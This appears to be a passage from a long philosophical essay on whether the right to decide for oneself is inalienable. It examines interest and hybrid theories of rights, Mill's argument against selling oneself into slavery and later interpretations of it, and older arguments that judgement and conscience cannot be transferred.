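Sreenivasan adds two less dramatic examples. A worker cannot waive her claim to safe working conditions, and a patient arguably cannot waive her claim to hear the standard facts about an operation before consenting to it. An employer's duty to provide a guard rail is much less weighty than the duty not to keep slaves, so a claim can be unwaivable without being especially weighty. American law seems to let patients waive disclosure, but Sreenivasan thinks such a waiver is incoherent on the usual account of informed consent, which requires a patient to understand the facts in order to consent.

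Raz's version is the most widely cited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a person has a right when, other things being equal, some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason to hold somebody else to be under a duty. Because the reason must be sufficient, many people who merely stand to gain do not have a right. If your spouse has a winning lottery ticket, you have a strong interest in the payout, but that interest alone probably could not put the lottery company under a duty to pay your spouse.

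Raz saw that journalists posed a problem for his definition. A journalist's own interest in hiding the names of her sources is slight, but her right to do so is weighty. He explained the difference by also counting the public's interest in a free press, which is served by protecting her interest. Sreenivasan objects that this uses the journalist to give other people's interests the standing of a right. If her own interest is too weak to justify the duty, he thinks we should say that press freedom rests largely on the general good.

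The same issue comes up with slavery contracts. Some reasons for refusing to enforce them concern third parties, such as workers whose wages the slaves would undercut, or police officers who would have to return runaways. These may be good reasons for a ban, but a ban that depends on them does not show that Ruth's own interest in freedom is too important for her to give up.

Kramer's version requires only that a right do something for its holder that would typically be in the interests of a being of her kind, whether or not her interests justify the right. So Ruth's claim against enslavement would be a right even if she would flourish as a slave, because freedom from slavery typically serves the interests of human beings. Infants and comatose adults can have rights for the same reason, even though they can't waive or enforce them.

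### How losing a power can help

If Ruth's right to decide for herself is inalienable, even her own consent cannot remove it. This immunity leaves her with fewer options, but it can still benefit her. It protects her from her own mistakes and, less obviously, changes how other people have reason to treat her. If nothing Ruth signs can make her Martin's slave, he gains nothing by flattering or threatening her into signing, or by waiting until she is in debt.

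The same mechanism explains why the immunity harmed the father in Block's example, who wanted to sell himself to a rich man to pay for his child's cure. The rich man would not pay for a promise the father could not make binding. So whether a person is better off without a power depends on whether the offers she loses are mostly good or bad for her.

Sometimes a person benefits from being unable to waive a right only if other people can't waive it either. Suppose Ruth is a nurse, and her hospital would like its nurses to handle a dangerous drug without protective equipment. If nurses can waive their claim to the equipment, the hospital may hire only those who do, and Ruth will have to choose between her safety and her job. If no nurse can waive it, the hospital can't make a waiver a condition of employment. But if Ruth were the only nurse who couldn't waive it, the hospital would hire someone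 else. She therefore has a reason to want a rule that covers every nurse, even though she might have signed the waiver without it.

### From an important interest to an inalienable right

The interest theory allows for inalienable rights, but it does not prove that there are any. The importance of an interest is a reason to give other people a weighty duty, but it does not show that the right's holder cannot release them from that duty. Everyone has a very important interest in not being cut open, yet a patient with appendicitis might die if she could not release her surgeon from his duty not to cut her. To show that a right is inalienable, one must also show that its holder is better off without the power to release others from the duty.

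That comparison can have different results for different powers over the same right. The appendicitis patient needs to be able to consent to an operation. But she could lose a great deal if she were also able to authorise her surgeon to operate on her whenever he likes for the rest of her life, and she would gain very little, since she can consent to each operation as it comes up.

Self-determination is similar. Ruth gains a lot from being able to let Martin choose for her, and she would be worse off if the law voided every such arrangement. But she can get nearly all of these benefits while keeping the power to dismiss him. So the interest theorist has a much better case against irrevocable surrender than against delegation she can revoke.

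Block's example of a father who would sell himself into slavery to save his child is a harder case. If the father's interests consist only in how his own life goes, slavery is bad for him even when it saves his child. Taking away his power to sell himself then protects his interests but defeats what he cares about most. If his interests include his child's survival, losing that power harms him. MacCormick and Kramer can both say that his claim against enslavement is a right, because such a claim is good for people in normal or typical cases. But someone who thinks the father should be able to waive the claim can agree that it is a right and still ask why his unusual circumstances make no difference.

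### People who decide badly or dislike deciding

Suppose Ruth has left three good jobs on impulse and lent her savings to a friend who disappeared. Martin is prudent and knows her well. If making her own choices matters only as a means to a good life, she would probably do better with Martin making them. Ruth is not the best judge of what is good for her, so an interest theorist cannot call her right inalienable simply because people are supposed to be the best judges of their own good.

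Delegation would already give her the benefit of Martin's judgement. Surrender would add only that she could not overrule him. That might be worth having if she is impulsive, because she is likely to dismiss Martin just when he tells her not to resign. However, she would also have no remedy if he became greedy or ill, or if he kept making choices that suited her at forty when she was sixty. These risks are fairly small in a two-year arrangement about work, but far larger when Martin controls everything for life, because he would also control the money and the friends she would need to protect herself.

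Now suppose Ruth decides well enough but hates doing it. A revocable delegation would relieve her of most choices, but she would still have to decide whether to keep Martin on, which might also be a burden. An irrevocable surrender would settle that question legally, though she might still lie awake regretting it. For most people this extra relief seems too small to justify the risk, but that is an empirical claim and may be false for some. If deciding is only a means to other goods, the case for inalienability depends on how often surrender turns out well.

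### The wise despot

The case would be stronger if deciding for oneself were good in itself. Pugh (2020) argues that it is in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, using what he calls the Personal Despot Argument. He argues against hedonists, who think that only happiness is good for its own sake and that autonomy, or governing one's own life, is good for a person only to the extent that it makes her happier.

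Pugh imagines a young man who goes into finance against his parents' advice, dislikes the career, and comes to regret the family life he gave up for it. A hedonist can reply that this man's autonomy did him no good, but that most people know what will make them happy, so pointing out that people make mistakes does not refute her. Refuting her requires an example of a life that contains more happiness than another and is still worse because someone else directs it.

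Pugh imagines a wise and benevolent friend who offers to run your affairs and would make you happier than you could make yourself. The philosopher James Griffin wrote that even if he were convinced of this, "I shall want to go on being my own master". Mill had similarly argued that a sensible person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own. If you would refuse the friend's offer, and would be right to, you value autonomy for its own sake.

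Pugh accepts that the pleasures the despot arranged for you would have some value, and that people may be able to realise certain values only by giving up autonomy. But he thinks that a good contributes more to a person's life when she has pursued it herself. On this view, even an interesting, well-paid career could be worth less to Ruth if Martin picked it for her than if she had chosen it herself.

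One may doubt how much the argument proves, because it is hard to imagine a despot who really knows best. People who refuse the offer may be thinking of actual relatives and officials, who make mistakes and have interests of their own. Their refusal would then show only that they distrust other people's judgement. Someone who has repeatedly failed to find suitable work might well accept the offer if she believed in the adviser's record. If the despot must leave when she asks, accepting his help looks more like hiring an expert than losing control of her life.

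Whether Ruth, who dislikes deciding, is worse off without autonomy also depends on what well-being is. Some philosophers think that getting what she wants is what is good for a person. On the simplest version of this view, autonomy is good for her only if she wants it, so if Ruth has never wanted it, she loses nothing by letting Martin rule her. Others, including Pugh, think that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Pugh counts autonomy among these things, so on this view Ruth loses something of value even if she is relieved to give it up.

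If Pugh is right, lifelong surrender means losing something valuable in itself, even when the master chooses perfectly. This strengthens the interest theorist's case by giving Ruth a reason to refuse a master. But a person can have good reason to give up something valuable in itself for something more valuable, as the father would give up his freedom for his child's life. The interest theorist therefore needs a further argument to show that Ruth has no power to accept a master.

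Someone who thinks autonomy is only a means need not accept Martin taking over by force, either. *The Euthyphro Dilemma, Assisted Dying, and a Virtue Ethics Approach to Autonomy* treats autonomy as a means to acting effectively in the world, but concludes that doctors should respect a competent patient's decision even when it will damage her ability to do so. Forcing her can't make her able to act effectively, and may do her serious psychological harm. The same reasoning would count against dragging Ruth back after she has left Martin, even if he is the better judge of where she should live.

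### The charge of paternalism

Taking a power away from someone for her own good looks like paternalism. According to Pino, even interest theorists have reason to be wary of inalienable rights, which can act as a "Trojan horse" for paternalism. Ruth, who wanted to make a contract, may find it strange to hear that her own right prevents her from doing so.

An interest theorist can reply that Ruth's disability doesn't limit her physical freedom. She may obey Martin for the rest of her life, and nobody will stop her. But she can't give him a right to her obedience, so he wrongs her if he uses force when she stops. Denying her that power is much milder than sending officials to remove her from his house. It also protects her from Martin's interference, which opponents of paternalism should count in its favour.

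The reply is good, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. By denying the father the power to bind himself, the law prevents his bargain with the rich man almost as effectively as a criminal penalty would. If the law does this for his own good, it is paternalistic, and the interest theorist must justify the paternalism even if she calls the disability a right.

Wenar says that one purpose of claims and immunities is to protect people against paternalism. In one of his examples, a defendant who wants to be punished has a right not to be made to present evidence that might acquit him. This right protects his choice from people who want to help him, and it may well be bad for him. So some immunities protect a person's decisions from other people's views about her welfare, while an immunity against her own consent makes one of her decisions ineffective. An interest theorist can defend both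 kinds but needs a different argument for each.

### Duties in disguise

Pino also objects to rights that their holders must exercise, and calls such a right "a set of duties in disguise". Having a right often brings duties with it. Property owners have to pay taxes, for example, and drivers have to insure their cars. Pino's objection applies instead when a person has a duty to exercise the right itself, and the right would have no special inalienability without that duty.

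The objection is especially awkward for the interest theory. Suppose a law required Ruth to make every major decision herself, because people get better at deciding with practice. This duty would serve her interests. If a right is whatever protects its holder's interests, it is unclear why the duty is not also one of her rights. Pino concludes that, without some restriction, the theory gives no principled way to tell a person's rights from her duties.

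He still favours the interest theory, provided that it treats only the possession of a right as inalienable. The interest theorist may then protect Ruth's ability to take back control, but may not use her right as a reason to make her exercise it. Some duties to decide for oneself might still be justified, such as a juror's duty to reach their own verdict, but one would have to defend them without appealing to the right to decide.

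This restriction also avoids part of the charge of paternalism, because someone who hates choosing can still hand her choices to others for as long as she likes. She only has to accept that she can change her mind, which is a much smaller burden than having to choose.

### Sreenivasan's hybrid theory

Sreenivasan's hybrid theory combines the two main theories of rights. In its final form, a person has a claim-right against someone else if and only if her degree of control over the other's duty matches, by design, the degree that advances her interests on balance. Control comes in degrees because a person may be able to enforce a duty without being able to waive it. "By design" means that she has that much control because it is good for her.

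Sreenivasan's example of partial control is the right of artists to the integrity of their work. The French painter Bernard Buffet decorated six panels of a refrigerator, which was sold at a charity auction in Paris. He regarded the panels as a single work and had signed only one. Half a year later the buyer offered one panel for sale separately, and Buffet sued and won. In France an artist cannot waive other people's duty to respect the work's integrity in advance, but can decide whether to sue when someone breaches it. Sreenivasan thinks this fits his theory, since the law limits artists' control to protect their own interests.

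The theory also allows someone else to exercise control on the holder's behalf. If Ruth falls into a coma and Martin can consent to her treatment, she still has the right, because he holds that power for her benefit. An earlier version of the hybrid would have counted Martin as a right-holder simply because he could waive the doctor's duty, and Sreenivasan revised it partly to avoid this result. So Martin's deciding for Ruth does not show that her right has passed to him.

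Sreenivasan did not apply the theory to Ruth's four arrangements, but one can do so by asking about Martin's duty not to force her to live as he chooses. (The hybrid covers only claims, so it doesn't directly explain her other powers and immunities.)

Advice raises no difficulty. Martin needs no release from his duty in order to recommend a job, and Ruth keeps full control over it.

In a revocable delegation, Ruth permits Martin to do things that would otherwise wrong her, such as opening her bank statements and moving her money, and she can withdraw the permission. This power is plainly good for her, because without it she could not employ an accountant or leave a sale to a solicitor while abroad. Even if she delegates foolishly, she can usually limit the damage by withdrawing her permission. On the hybrid view, her right should therefore include the power to delegate.

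A fixed-term surrender is harder to assess. A hospital may train Ruth at great expense only if she commits herself to stay for two years, so she may gain from being able to commit herself. But requiring her to repay the training costs if she leaves early would usually satisfy the hospital. She rarely gains more by giving up all power to leave, and even more rarely by letting Martin bring her back by force. The impulsive Ruth might be an exception. Under the hybrid, the right amount of control therefore depends on the person, the field, the length of the term and what happens if she leaves.

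Lifelong surrender is the clearest case for a disability, meaning the lack of a power to waive a right. Ruth would be giving up control over every duty that protects her from Martin, including her ability to complain if he broke his side of the bargain. Almost anybody would be better off without the power to do this. If the law withholds that power for this reason, then on the hybrid theory Ruth has a right against enslavement that she can't give up.

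Suppose the father would be better off with the power to sell himself, but the law denies it to him to protect other desperate people, whom buyers would exploit. His lack of control then doesn't match what is good for him. Sreenivasan accepts that artists would have no claim-right to the integrity of their work if they could not waive the duty to preserve it only because the public needed its artistic heritage. By the same reasoning, the father would have no claim-right against enslavement, although everyone would still have a duty not to enslave him. This is hard to believe. Kramer's version avoids this result because the father's claim typically serves human beings, whether or not it serves him.

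A similar problem arises if the law gives people too much control. If a country enforces slavery contracts and the power to make them is bad for Ruth, she has more control over Martin's duty not to enslave her than is good for her. Read strictly, the hybrid then implies that she has no claim-right against enslavement, even before she signs anything. One could call her right defective, but it seems wrong to say that she has none.

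### Wenar's and Setiya's alternatives

Wenar thinks both main theories fail because each gives all rights a single function. A judge's right to sentence criminals does not exist for the judge's benefit, and a claim against torture does not give its holder a choice. He instead lists six functions: rights may exempt people from a duty, give them discretion, authorise them to change other people's positions, protect them, provide for them, or entitle them to some performance. On this account, Ruth's claim against enslavement can be a right because it protects her, whether or not she can waive it.

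Wenar says his aims are mainly descriptive, and he thinks analyzing the word "right" cannot settle the moral dispute between those who put freedom first and those who put welfare first. His account thus removes a conceptual obstacle to inalienable rights, as the interest theory does, but leaves open whether Ruth has one.

In *What is a Right?*, Setiya (2025) rejects the will and interest theories and explains natural rights by the reasons that rational consent supplies. On his account, if Ruth has a claim-right that Martin do something, his lack of consent gives her no reason to refrain from making him do it. For example, if she has a claim that he leave her flat, his wish to stay gives her no reason not to put him out.

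Setiya's account, applied to the slavery contract, focuses on what Ruth wants when Martin tries to enforce it. If the contract gives Martin a claim to her obedience, her refusal after ten years is no reason for him not to make her obey. Someone who thinks her refusal still counts must deny that he has the claim. But a defender of the contract can repeat Block's reply that she agreed in advance, and add that a borrower's reluctance to repay a loan doesn't cancel the debt. Anyone who rejects this defense must explain why agreeing to a master differs from agreeing to a debt.

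## Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void because it ends the signer's freedom. A borrower, by contrast, can repay a loan and still run her own life. Mill's argument takes up less than a page, and philosophers still disagree about how to interpret it and whether he was entitled to use it.

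### The passage and its context

The essay's main principle is that society may use force or the pressure of public opinion against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. Mill writes that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant", and that "the individual is sovereign" over his own body and mind. Other people may reason or plead with someone who is about to ruin his life, but they may not compel him.

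Mill applied this principle strictly. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky and the man is in his right mind, others should only warn him and let him decide. Mill also thought that the law must tolerate gambling, and that the state should not tax alcohol just to make people drink less.

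One would therefore expect Mill to let Ruth become Martin's slave, since she is an adult and the contract concerns only the two of them. She agrees to any harm it does her, and Mill exempts from regulation conduct that affects others "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". Frank Lovett, in a chapter of Ten's collection *Mill's On Liberty* (2009), points out that slavery has to be an exception to an exception. Society may regulate harmful conduct unless the victim consents to the harm, but it may regulate slavery even if she does.

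The passage comes in chapter V, where Mill applies his principle to practical questions. He has just said that people may settle by agreement whatever concerns only themselves, and should generally keep those agreements even if they change their minds. But he observes that probably every country makes exceptions. Courts do not hold people to agreements that violate the rights of third parties, and they sometimes release people from an agreement because it harms them. His extreme case is a person who sells himself as a slave. Mill says that neither law nor public opinion would enforce the sale in England and most other "civilised countries".

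### The argument step by step

One can set out Mill's reasoning in six steps.

1. When a person's voluntary act harms nobody else, the reason for not interfering is consideration for her liberty.
2. Her choice is evidence that what she chooses is desirable, or at least endurable, to her, and she usually does best if she can pursue her good in her own way.
3. A person who sells herself as a slave gives up every use of her liberty after that one act.
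4. Once she is a slave, the fact that she stays is no evidence that the life suits her, because she cannot leave.
5. The reason for respecting her choices therefore does not support holding her to this one.
6. So law and public opinion may treat the contract as void.

The fourth step is easy to overlook because Mill ends with a more memorable remark, that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". Suppose Ruth serves Martin for ten years. Her staying is good evidence that she finds the arrangement bearable if she could have left on any day, but it is no evidence of this if the police would have brought her back.

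The memorable remark is less convincing on its own. If freedom means having options, someone who may sell herself has one more option than someone who may not. The father in Block's example, who wanted to sell himself to pay for his child's cure, would have welcomed that option. Mill cannot show by definition that it is not a freedom, but he can say that it defeats the purpose for which he values a person's other options. The second and fourth steps of the argument state that purpose.

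The argument also has a gap between its fifth and sixth steps. Mill may have shown that one reason for respecting Ruth's choice no longer applies, but he has not yet given a reason to set the choice aside. People should generally keep their agreements, and Martin may have relied on hers. The missing premise is probably one Mill states just before the passage, that a court may release a person from an agreement because it is injurious to her. If so, he is appealing to Ruth's own good, which his main principle seems to forbid.

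### Limited engagements and Humboldt

Mill says that his reasons are "evidently of far wider application" than slavery, but that the necessities of life limit them everywhere. People continually have to accept some restriction of their freedom, though they never have to give it up altogether. Ruth, for example, could hardly work as a nurse without agreeing to turn up for her shifts.

Mill then turns to other agreements that concern only the people who make them. He thinks the parties should always be able to release each other by mutual consent. Even when one of them refuses, he doubts that the other should ever be completely bound, except in agreements about "money or money's worth". So he does treat serving a master differently from owing a debt, and Ruth should have some right to back out of a promise of service even if she has none to back out of a loan.

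Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian philosopher and statesman whom Mill admired, had gone further. He thought agreements about personal relations or services should never be legally binding beyond a limited time. He also thought either spouse should be able to end a marriage simply by declaring the wish to end it, because a marriage fails in its purpose unless both spouses' feelings are in harmony with it.

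Mill replies that the question is more complicated. Suppose Ruth has promised to let Martin manage her career for two years, and he has given up his own job and moved to Aberdeen to do it. Mill holds that someone who encourages another person to build part of his life around her conduct acquires new moral obligations to him. Other considerations may outweigh these obligations, but Ruth cannot ignore them. If a married couple has children, both parents also have obligations to them.

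Yet Mill would not make a reluctant party carry out the contract however unhappy it made her. He says the obligations should not make "much difference" to people's legal freedom to leave, but they make a great difference to their moral freedom. So Ruth might be legally free to leave Martin after six months and still treat him badly by doing so.

Riley (1998), in *Mill on Liberty*, presents Mill as rejecting Humboldt's view as too simple, whereas Lovett quotes Humboldt's proposals as if they were Mill's own. Mill's position lies between these descriptions. He nearly agrees with Humboldt about the law, saying "not much difference" where Humboldt says none. His main objection is that Humboldt neglects what people who leave an agreement may owe to those who relied on them.

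### Irrevocable decisions about a distant future

Mill gave a separate argument against permanent commitments in his economics textbook, *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848). In book V, chapter XI, he asks when governments should leave people alone. He answers that they usually should, because people are the best judges of their own interests. One of his exceptions, which Dworkin quotes at length in *Paternalism*, is the person who "attempts to decide irrevocably now" what will be best for her at some distant time.

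Mill argues that people should be trusted about their own interests when they judge from personal experience, especially present experience. A person who signs away her next forty years judges before she has had the experience, and she cannot correct her judgement if experience proves it wrong. Her staying is not evidence in the contract's favour, for the reason he later gave in *On Liberty*. Her signature is usually not much better evidence, since she may have been young and had no real knowledge of what she was agreeing to.

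Mill wanted the law to be "extremely jealous" of permanent contracts, meaning very suspicious, but he did not conclude that they should all be void. The law should refuse to recognise one if the person making it could not competently judge the obligations. If it did recognise one, it should make sure the parties had thought carefully beforehand, and an impartial authority should be able to release them for good reason. Mill thought this applied especially to marriage.

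Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose 1,000 people surrender their choices to someone else for 40 years. Compared with running their own lives, 700 of them gain 1 unit of well-being a year and 300 lose 4 units a year. Each person finds out which group she is in only after one year. Those who leave go back to running their own lives and neither gain nor lose from then on.

| Rule | The 700 who gain | The 300 who lose | Total |
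|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can leave | +28,000 | −48,000 | −20,000 |
| The losers leave after one year | +28,000 | −1,200 | +26,800 |

If nobody can leave, the people who sign lose 20 units each on average. Signing may still look sensible, because each person has a 70 per cent chance of gaining, and most of those who sign will be pleased that they did. If the losers can leave after a year, the average is a gain of 26.8 units, and it stays positive as long as they leave within about 23 years.

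Some people might also leave when they would have done better to stay. If 200 of the 700 gainers gave up after a difficult first year, the total would fall to 19,000 units, which is still far better than a loss of 20,000. A more serious problem is that the power to leave might reduce the gains, for instance because whoever is in charge takes less trouble over people who may go. If it halved the gains, and the losers lost only 1 unit a year instead of 4, the total would be 13,700 units when the losers could leave after a year and 16,000 when nobody could leave. So permanence can do more good than harm, but only in fairly special circumstances.

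Unlike the argument in *On Liberty*, this one concerns how well people judge, and it would apply even to a permanent commitment that left most of a person's freedom intact. It is weaker for shorter commitments. In the invented example, an unhappy person who can't leave loses 160 units over 40 years but only 8 over two. The argument is also weaker when someone has relevant experience. If Ruth had lived under Martin's direction for fifteen years and wanted to make the arrangement permanent, Mill could not say that she was judging without any experience of it, though she still could not know what Martin would be like at eighty.

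### Preserving freedom or protecting autonomy

Gerald Dworkin found two arguments against paternalism in Mill. The first is utilitarian, meaning that it depends on what makes people better off. Individuals know their own circumstances better than officials do and care more about their own welfare, so compelling them for their own good usually does more harm than good. Dworkin objected that what is usually true cannot justify an absolute ban on paternalism. Stopping a man from selling himself into slavery may be the lesser evil. In economics, Mill himself claimed only a presumption against interference.

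The second argument is that coercing an adult for his own good denies his status as an independent person. On this view, being able to choose is good even when the choice is unwise. Dworkin thought this explained why Mill's ban on such coercion was absolute, and he took slavery to be the one exception Mill allowed.

Dworkin explained the exception by the need to preserve a person's liberty to make future choices. On this reading, refusing to enforce Ruth's contract takes away one choice but preserves thousands of others. In a passage quoted in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?* (Sneddon, 2001), Dworkin drew from the exception the general principle that paternalism is justified only to preserve "a wider range of freedom" for the person concerned. Sneddon reports that Dworkin thought this principle would also justify laws requiring seat belts and motorcycle helmets.

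This principle is attractive, but it is hard to find in Mill. The man on the risky bridge may also lose all his future choices, yet Mill would only warn him. If Mill had wanted people to have as much freedom as possible over their whole lives, he should have been willing to stop anyone who took a large enough risk. In the slavery passage, he says that the seller gives up all further use of his freedom, and he does not compare amounts of it.

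In *Mill versus paternalism*, Arneson (1980) defends Mill's absolute ban on paternalism and distinguishes freedom from autonomy. Freedom is the opportunity to act on one's desires, while autonomy is the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for the consequences. Paternalism can increase a person's freedom by giving her more choices later, but it reduces her autonomy because someone else decides for her. A helmet law, for example, may keep a motorcyclist alive to make more choices, but it overrides his choice to ride without a helmet.

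Arneson's distinction explains why Mill would reject helmet laws, but it makes the slavery passage harder to explain. Ruth's decision to obey Martin is a voluntary choice about her own life, and a court that voids the contract relieves her of one of its consequences. On Arneson's definition, this seems to increase her freedom at the expense of her autonomy. If Mill cared only about autonomy in this sense, he should have opposed voiding such contracts.

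Sneddon instead distinguishes making autonomous choices (shallow autonomy) from being an autonomous person (deep autonomy). Ruth has shallow autonomy if she wants to obey Martin and also wants to have that desire, but she has deep autonomy only if she rules herself. Sneddon argues that protecting deep autonomy can justify limiting shallow autonomy, so a state may refuse to let a person choose to stop ruling herself.

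This may be a better account of what is wrong with slavery than Mill's own, and Sneddon presents it as a correction of Mill. But it could justify more interference than Mill would accept. If Ruth always followed Martin's advice, she might rule herself very little, and officials who wanted to protect her deep autonomy would have a reason to separate them.

### Whether refusing to enforce the contract is paternalistic

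Feinberg called Mill's treatment of slavery "paternalistic in spirit". Fuchs (2001), in *Autonomy, slavery, and Mill's critique of paternalism*, describes a wider charge of inconsistency. Critics say Mill condemns paternalism but endorses many examples of it, and claims to be a utilitarian but treats personal autonomy as the greatest good. Dworkin also counted the rule against slavery contracts as paternalistic. The rule punishes nobody, but it aims to protect people by making it impossible for them to carry out a plan.

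Riley thinks Mill was consistent, and says that C. L. Ten took a similar view in an earlier book. He argues that a slavery contract creates no difficulty as long as the slave wants to do what the master wants. But if she changes her mind, a society that has recognised the contract must help to keep her in slavery against her will. Riley argues that a society that recognises voluntary slavery can no longer tell it apart from involuntary slavery. Society may therefore refuse to enforce any slavery contract to prevent masters from harming unwilling slaves, since Mill's principle allows it to prevent harm to others.

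Riley is right to concentrate on what happens when the slave changes her mind, but the difficulty would remain even if officials could tell willing slaves from unwilling ones. Suppose Ruth has sold herself into slavery, and an official visits every year to ask whether she wants to leave. If she said yes, he would know she was unwilling, but the contract would still require him to keep her there. Block would add that she agreed to this in advance, so Riley needs to explain why her present wishes matter more than that agreement.

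A simpler defence is to apply Mill's principle to the police. When Ruth runs away and Martin asks them to bring her back, he is asking society to use force against an unwilling adult. Mill's principle allows this only to prevent harm to someone else. Martin does suffer some harm, since he loses a service he was counting on. But as Riley says of contracts generally, society need not enforce every agreement it has the authority to enforce. Losing an expected service seems a poor reason to force Ruth to serve Martin for life, and he could get his money back instead.

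Society might also refuse to enforce a slavery contract for its own reasons. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, people may not want to take part in enforcing wicked contracts, and they could refuse even if they rejected all paternalism. This is a reasonable policy, but Mill's argument concerns the liberty and good of the person who sells herself.

Feinberg's charge is therefore partly right, because Mill appeals to Ruth's own good when he explains why her contract should be void. But his rule, like the disability that interest theorists defend, leaves her free to keep obeying Martin, so it departs from his principle much less than a law against taking risks would.

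### Dying for a cause

If a choice loses its protection because it ends the chooser's liberty, a choice to die for others should lose its protection too. Suppose Ruth stays in a bombarded hospital with patients too ill to travel, knowing that she will almost certainly be killed. She gives up every future use of her liberty, just as someone who sells himself into slavery does. Yet it would be strange for Mill to say that the police could drag her out for her own sake.

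The bioethicist Richard Doerflinger, whom Sneddon discusses, accepts a similar conclusion. He compares assisted suicide to selling oneself into slavery, and thinks that people who value freedom should not help anyone to die, because death ends freedom. One might reply that a dead person, unlike a slave, does not go on living without freedom. Doerflinger answers that anyone who thinks a slave is worse off than a dead person must value a little freedom less than none at all.

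Doerflinger's answer is a serious problem for anyone who thinks Mill wanted to preserve as much freedom as possible. A slave may still decide a few things for herself, and her master may release her one day. If the amount of freedom were all that mattered, society would have more reason to stop Ruth from staying in the hospital than from becoming Martin's slave.

The fourth step of Mill's argument supports a better reply. Other people force a slave to remain in a condition she may have come to hate, whereas nobody keeps a dead person in any condition. Riley makes a similar point about suicide, which leaves no one who could later change her mind, as a slave might. Ruth can also leave the hospital at any time before the bombs fall. If she had promised to stay, Mill's argument would count against forcing her to keep the promise, but not against letting her stay.

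This reply means giving up the simple claim that people may never use their liberty to end it. The objection to selling oneself becomes that the slave gives someone else authority to override choices she will still want to make. Mill's own view of suicide is less clear. Riley takes the bridge example to suggest that Mill would stop a person from walking to certain death. But Mill explains that the man may be stopped because he does not want to fall, which would not be true of someone who knew the bridge would collapse and crossed it anyway.

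### Partial and gradual surrender

Lovett argues that Mill's reasoning either applies to far too much or fails to explain what is special about slavery. Mill usually treats freedom as the absence of interference. On that view, an employment contract or a car loan also reduces a person's freedom. Permanence doesn't distinguish slavery either, since the sale of a painting is also permanent. Having children restricts a person's freedom greatly and permanently, yet Mill did not think this alone was a reason to stop people from having them.

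One might reply, as Lovett says Feinberg does, that people may give up some of their freedom as long as they keep a minimum. Lovett answers that a person can fall below that minimum gradually. She might have children, buy a large house, take a demanding job to pay for it, and buy an expensive car to get to the job. Each decision is reasonable, but together they may leave her with hardly any time or money of her own. To prevent this, society would have to check everyone's remaining freedom before letting them take on another commitment, and Mill would have hated such a system.

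A kind master causes the opposite problem. Suppose Martin rarely gives Ruth orders and lets her spend most days as she likes. If freedom is just the absence of interference, she might be freer as his slave than as an overworked parent with a mortgage.

Lovett thinks Mill needed an older idea of freedom, as independence from another person's arbitrary power. An overworked parent has many obligations, but nobody may order her about in everything. If Ruth is Martin's slave, he may start giving her orders tomorrow, even if he has given none for years, and she would have no right to refuse. This idea of freedom explains why slavery is objectionable even under a kind master, and why it differs from having many commitments.

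Mill came close to this idea in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), which Lovett contrasts with *On Liberty*. In *On Liberty*, Mill disapproved of Mormon polygamy but was willing to tolerate it, partly because the women had consented and provided that they could leave. In *The Subjection of Women*, he argued that wives' consent did not justify the power the law gave their husbands, even though many husbands never used it. Women had few other ways to live, so it was reasonable for them to accept marriage on bad terms. Mill wanted them to have equal rights and access to other work, so that they would not have to accept a master to have a home. He did not propose to forbid them to marry.

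Lovett's idea partly applies to Ruth's fixed-term surrender. She depends on Martin's will, but only in her work and only for two years. The objection is stronger the more of her life he controls and the harder it is for her to leave.

### Which reading fits the text

The passage is best read as explaining how far Mill's reason for respecting people's choices extends. He starts from "the reason for not interfering" with voluntary acts and says that the person who sells himself "defeats, in his own case, the very purpose" of letting him dispose of himself. Lovett reads Mill similarly, as saying that taking the principle of respect for consent this far would undermine its purpose. He recommends Archard (1990), *Freedom Not to be Free*, for a longer discussion.

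The other readings fit parts of the text. Mill cared about people's future choices, as Dworkin says, but he proposed no general policy of increasing them. He also cared about people directing their own lives, though not about giving effect to every choice they make. Feinberg's argument depends on doubts about the seller's consent, but Mill did not doubt it. He calls the act voluntary and mentions no pressure, fraud or confusion. In the *Principles* he questions how well people can judge a permanent commitment, but a person can judge badly and still choose voluntarily.

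On this reading, the slavery passage does not by itself make Ruth's fixed-term surrender void, because two years under Martin's direction at work would not end her liberty. To argue that she should be able to leave early, Mill would have to rely on his doubts about binding promises of personal service and on his remarks in the *Principles* about judging something before experiencing it.

The passage also does not show that Ruth would owe Martin nothing if she broke a lifelong contract. If Martin had sold his house to support her, Mill's reply to Humboldt suggests that she might owe him some compensation, though not obedience.

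## The view that judgement and responsibility cannot be transferred

Some philosophers think that a person cannot transfer her judgement about what to do, or her responsibility for doing it, to someone else. A borrower can repay a loan by handing over money, which is as useful to the lender as it was to her. But to become Martin's slave, Ruth would have to hand over her judgement and responsibility, so on this view her slavery contract fails however freely she signs it.

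Some who hold this view conclude that the right to decide cannot be transferred, others that transferring it is wrong, and others only that courts should not enforce the transfer. On this last view, Ruth may still have a moral duty to obey. The arguments also differ in whether they cover choices that affect only Ruth, such as which flat she lives in.

### Belief and conscience

The older arguments concern religion. In *Inalienable rights and liberal-contractarian theories of justice*, Ellerman (2008) traces them through the Reformation and quotes Martin Luther, who wrote in 1523 that rulers could control what people said and did but not what they believed. Luther thought that nobody could believe for another person, just as nobody could go to heaven or hell for another person.

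The Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson argued in *A System of Moral Philosophy* (1755) that a right is alienable only if its holder can transfer it to someone else and some human good may require her to do so. Ruth's right to her computer meets both conditions, since a buyer can use the computer as well as she can, and people benefit from trade. Her right to judge for herself what is true is inalienable because it fails both. She can't start believing that the earth is flat because Martin orders her to, and no good would come of making her say it.

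Hutcheson accepted that people sometimes believe things on another person's word. If Ruth has already concluded that Martin is very wise, his opinion may be enough evidence for her, though Hutcheson thought this happened to "a weak mind". Spinoza had similarly admitted in 1670, in a passage reprinted in *Source-Paper on Inalienability Theory*, a collection of quotations, that one person's judgement can depend so heavily on another's words that the other person may be said to rule it. But he denied that anyone could give up the right to judge, even by consenting. Ruth may trust Martin for years, but her trust depends on what she knows about him. If she discovers that he has been lying to her, a promise to keep believing him will not restore it.

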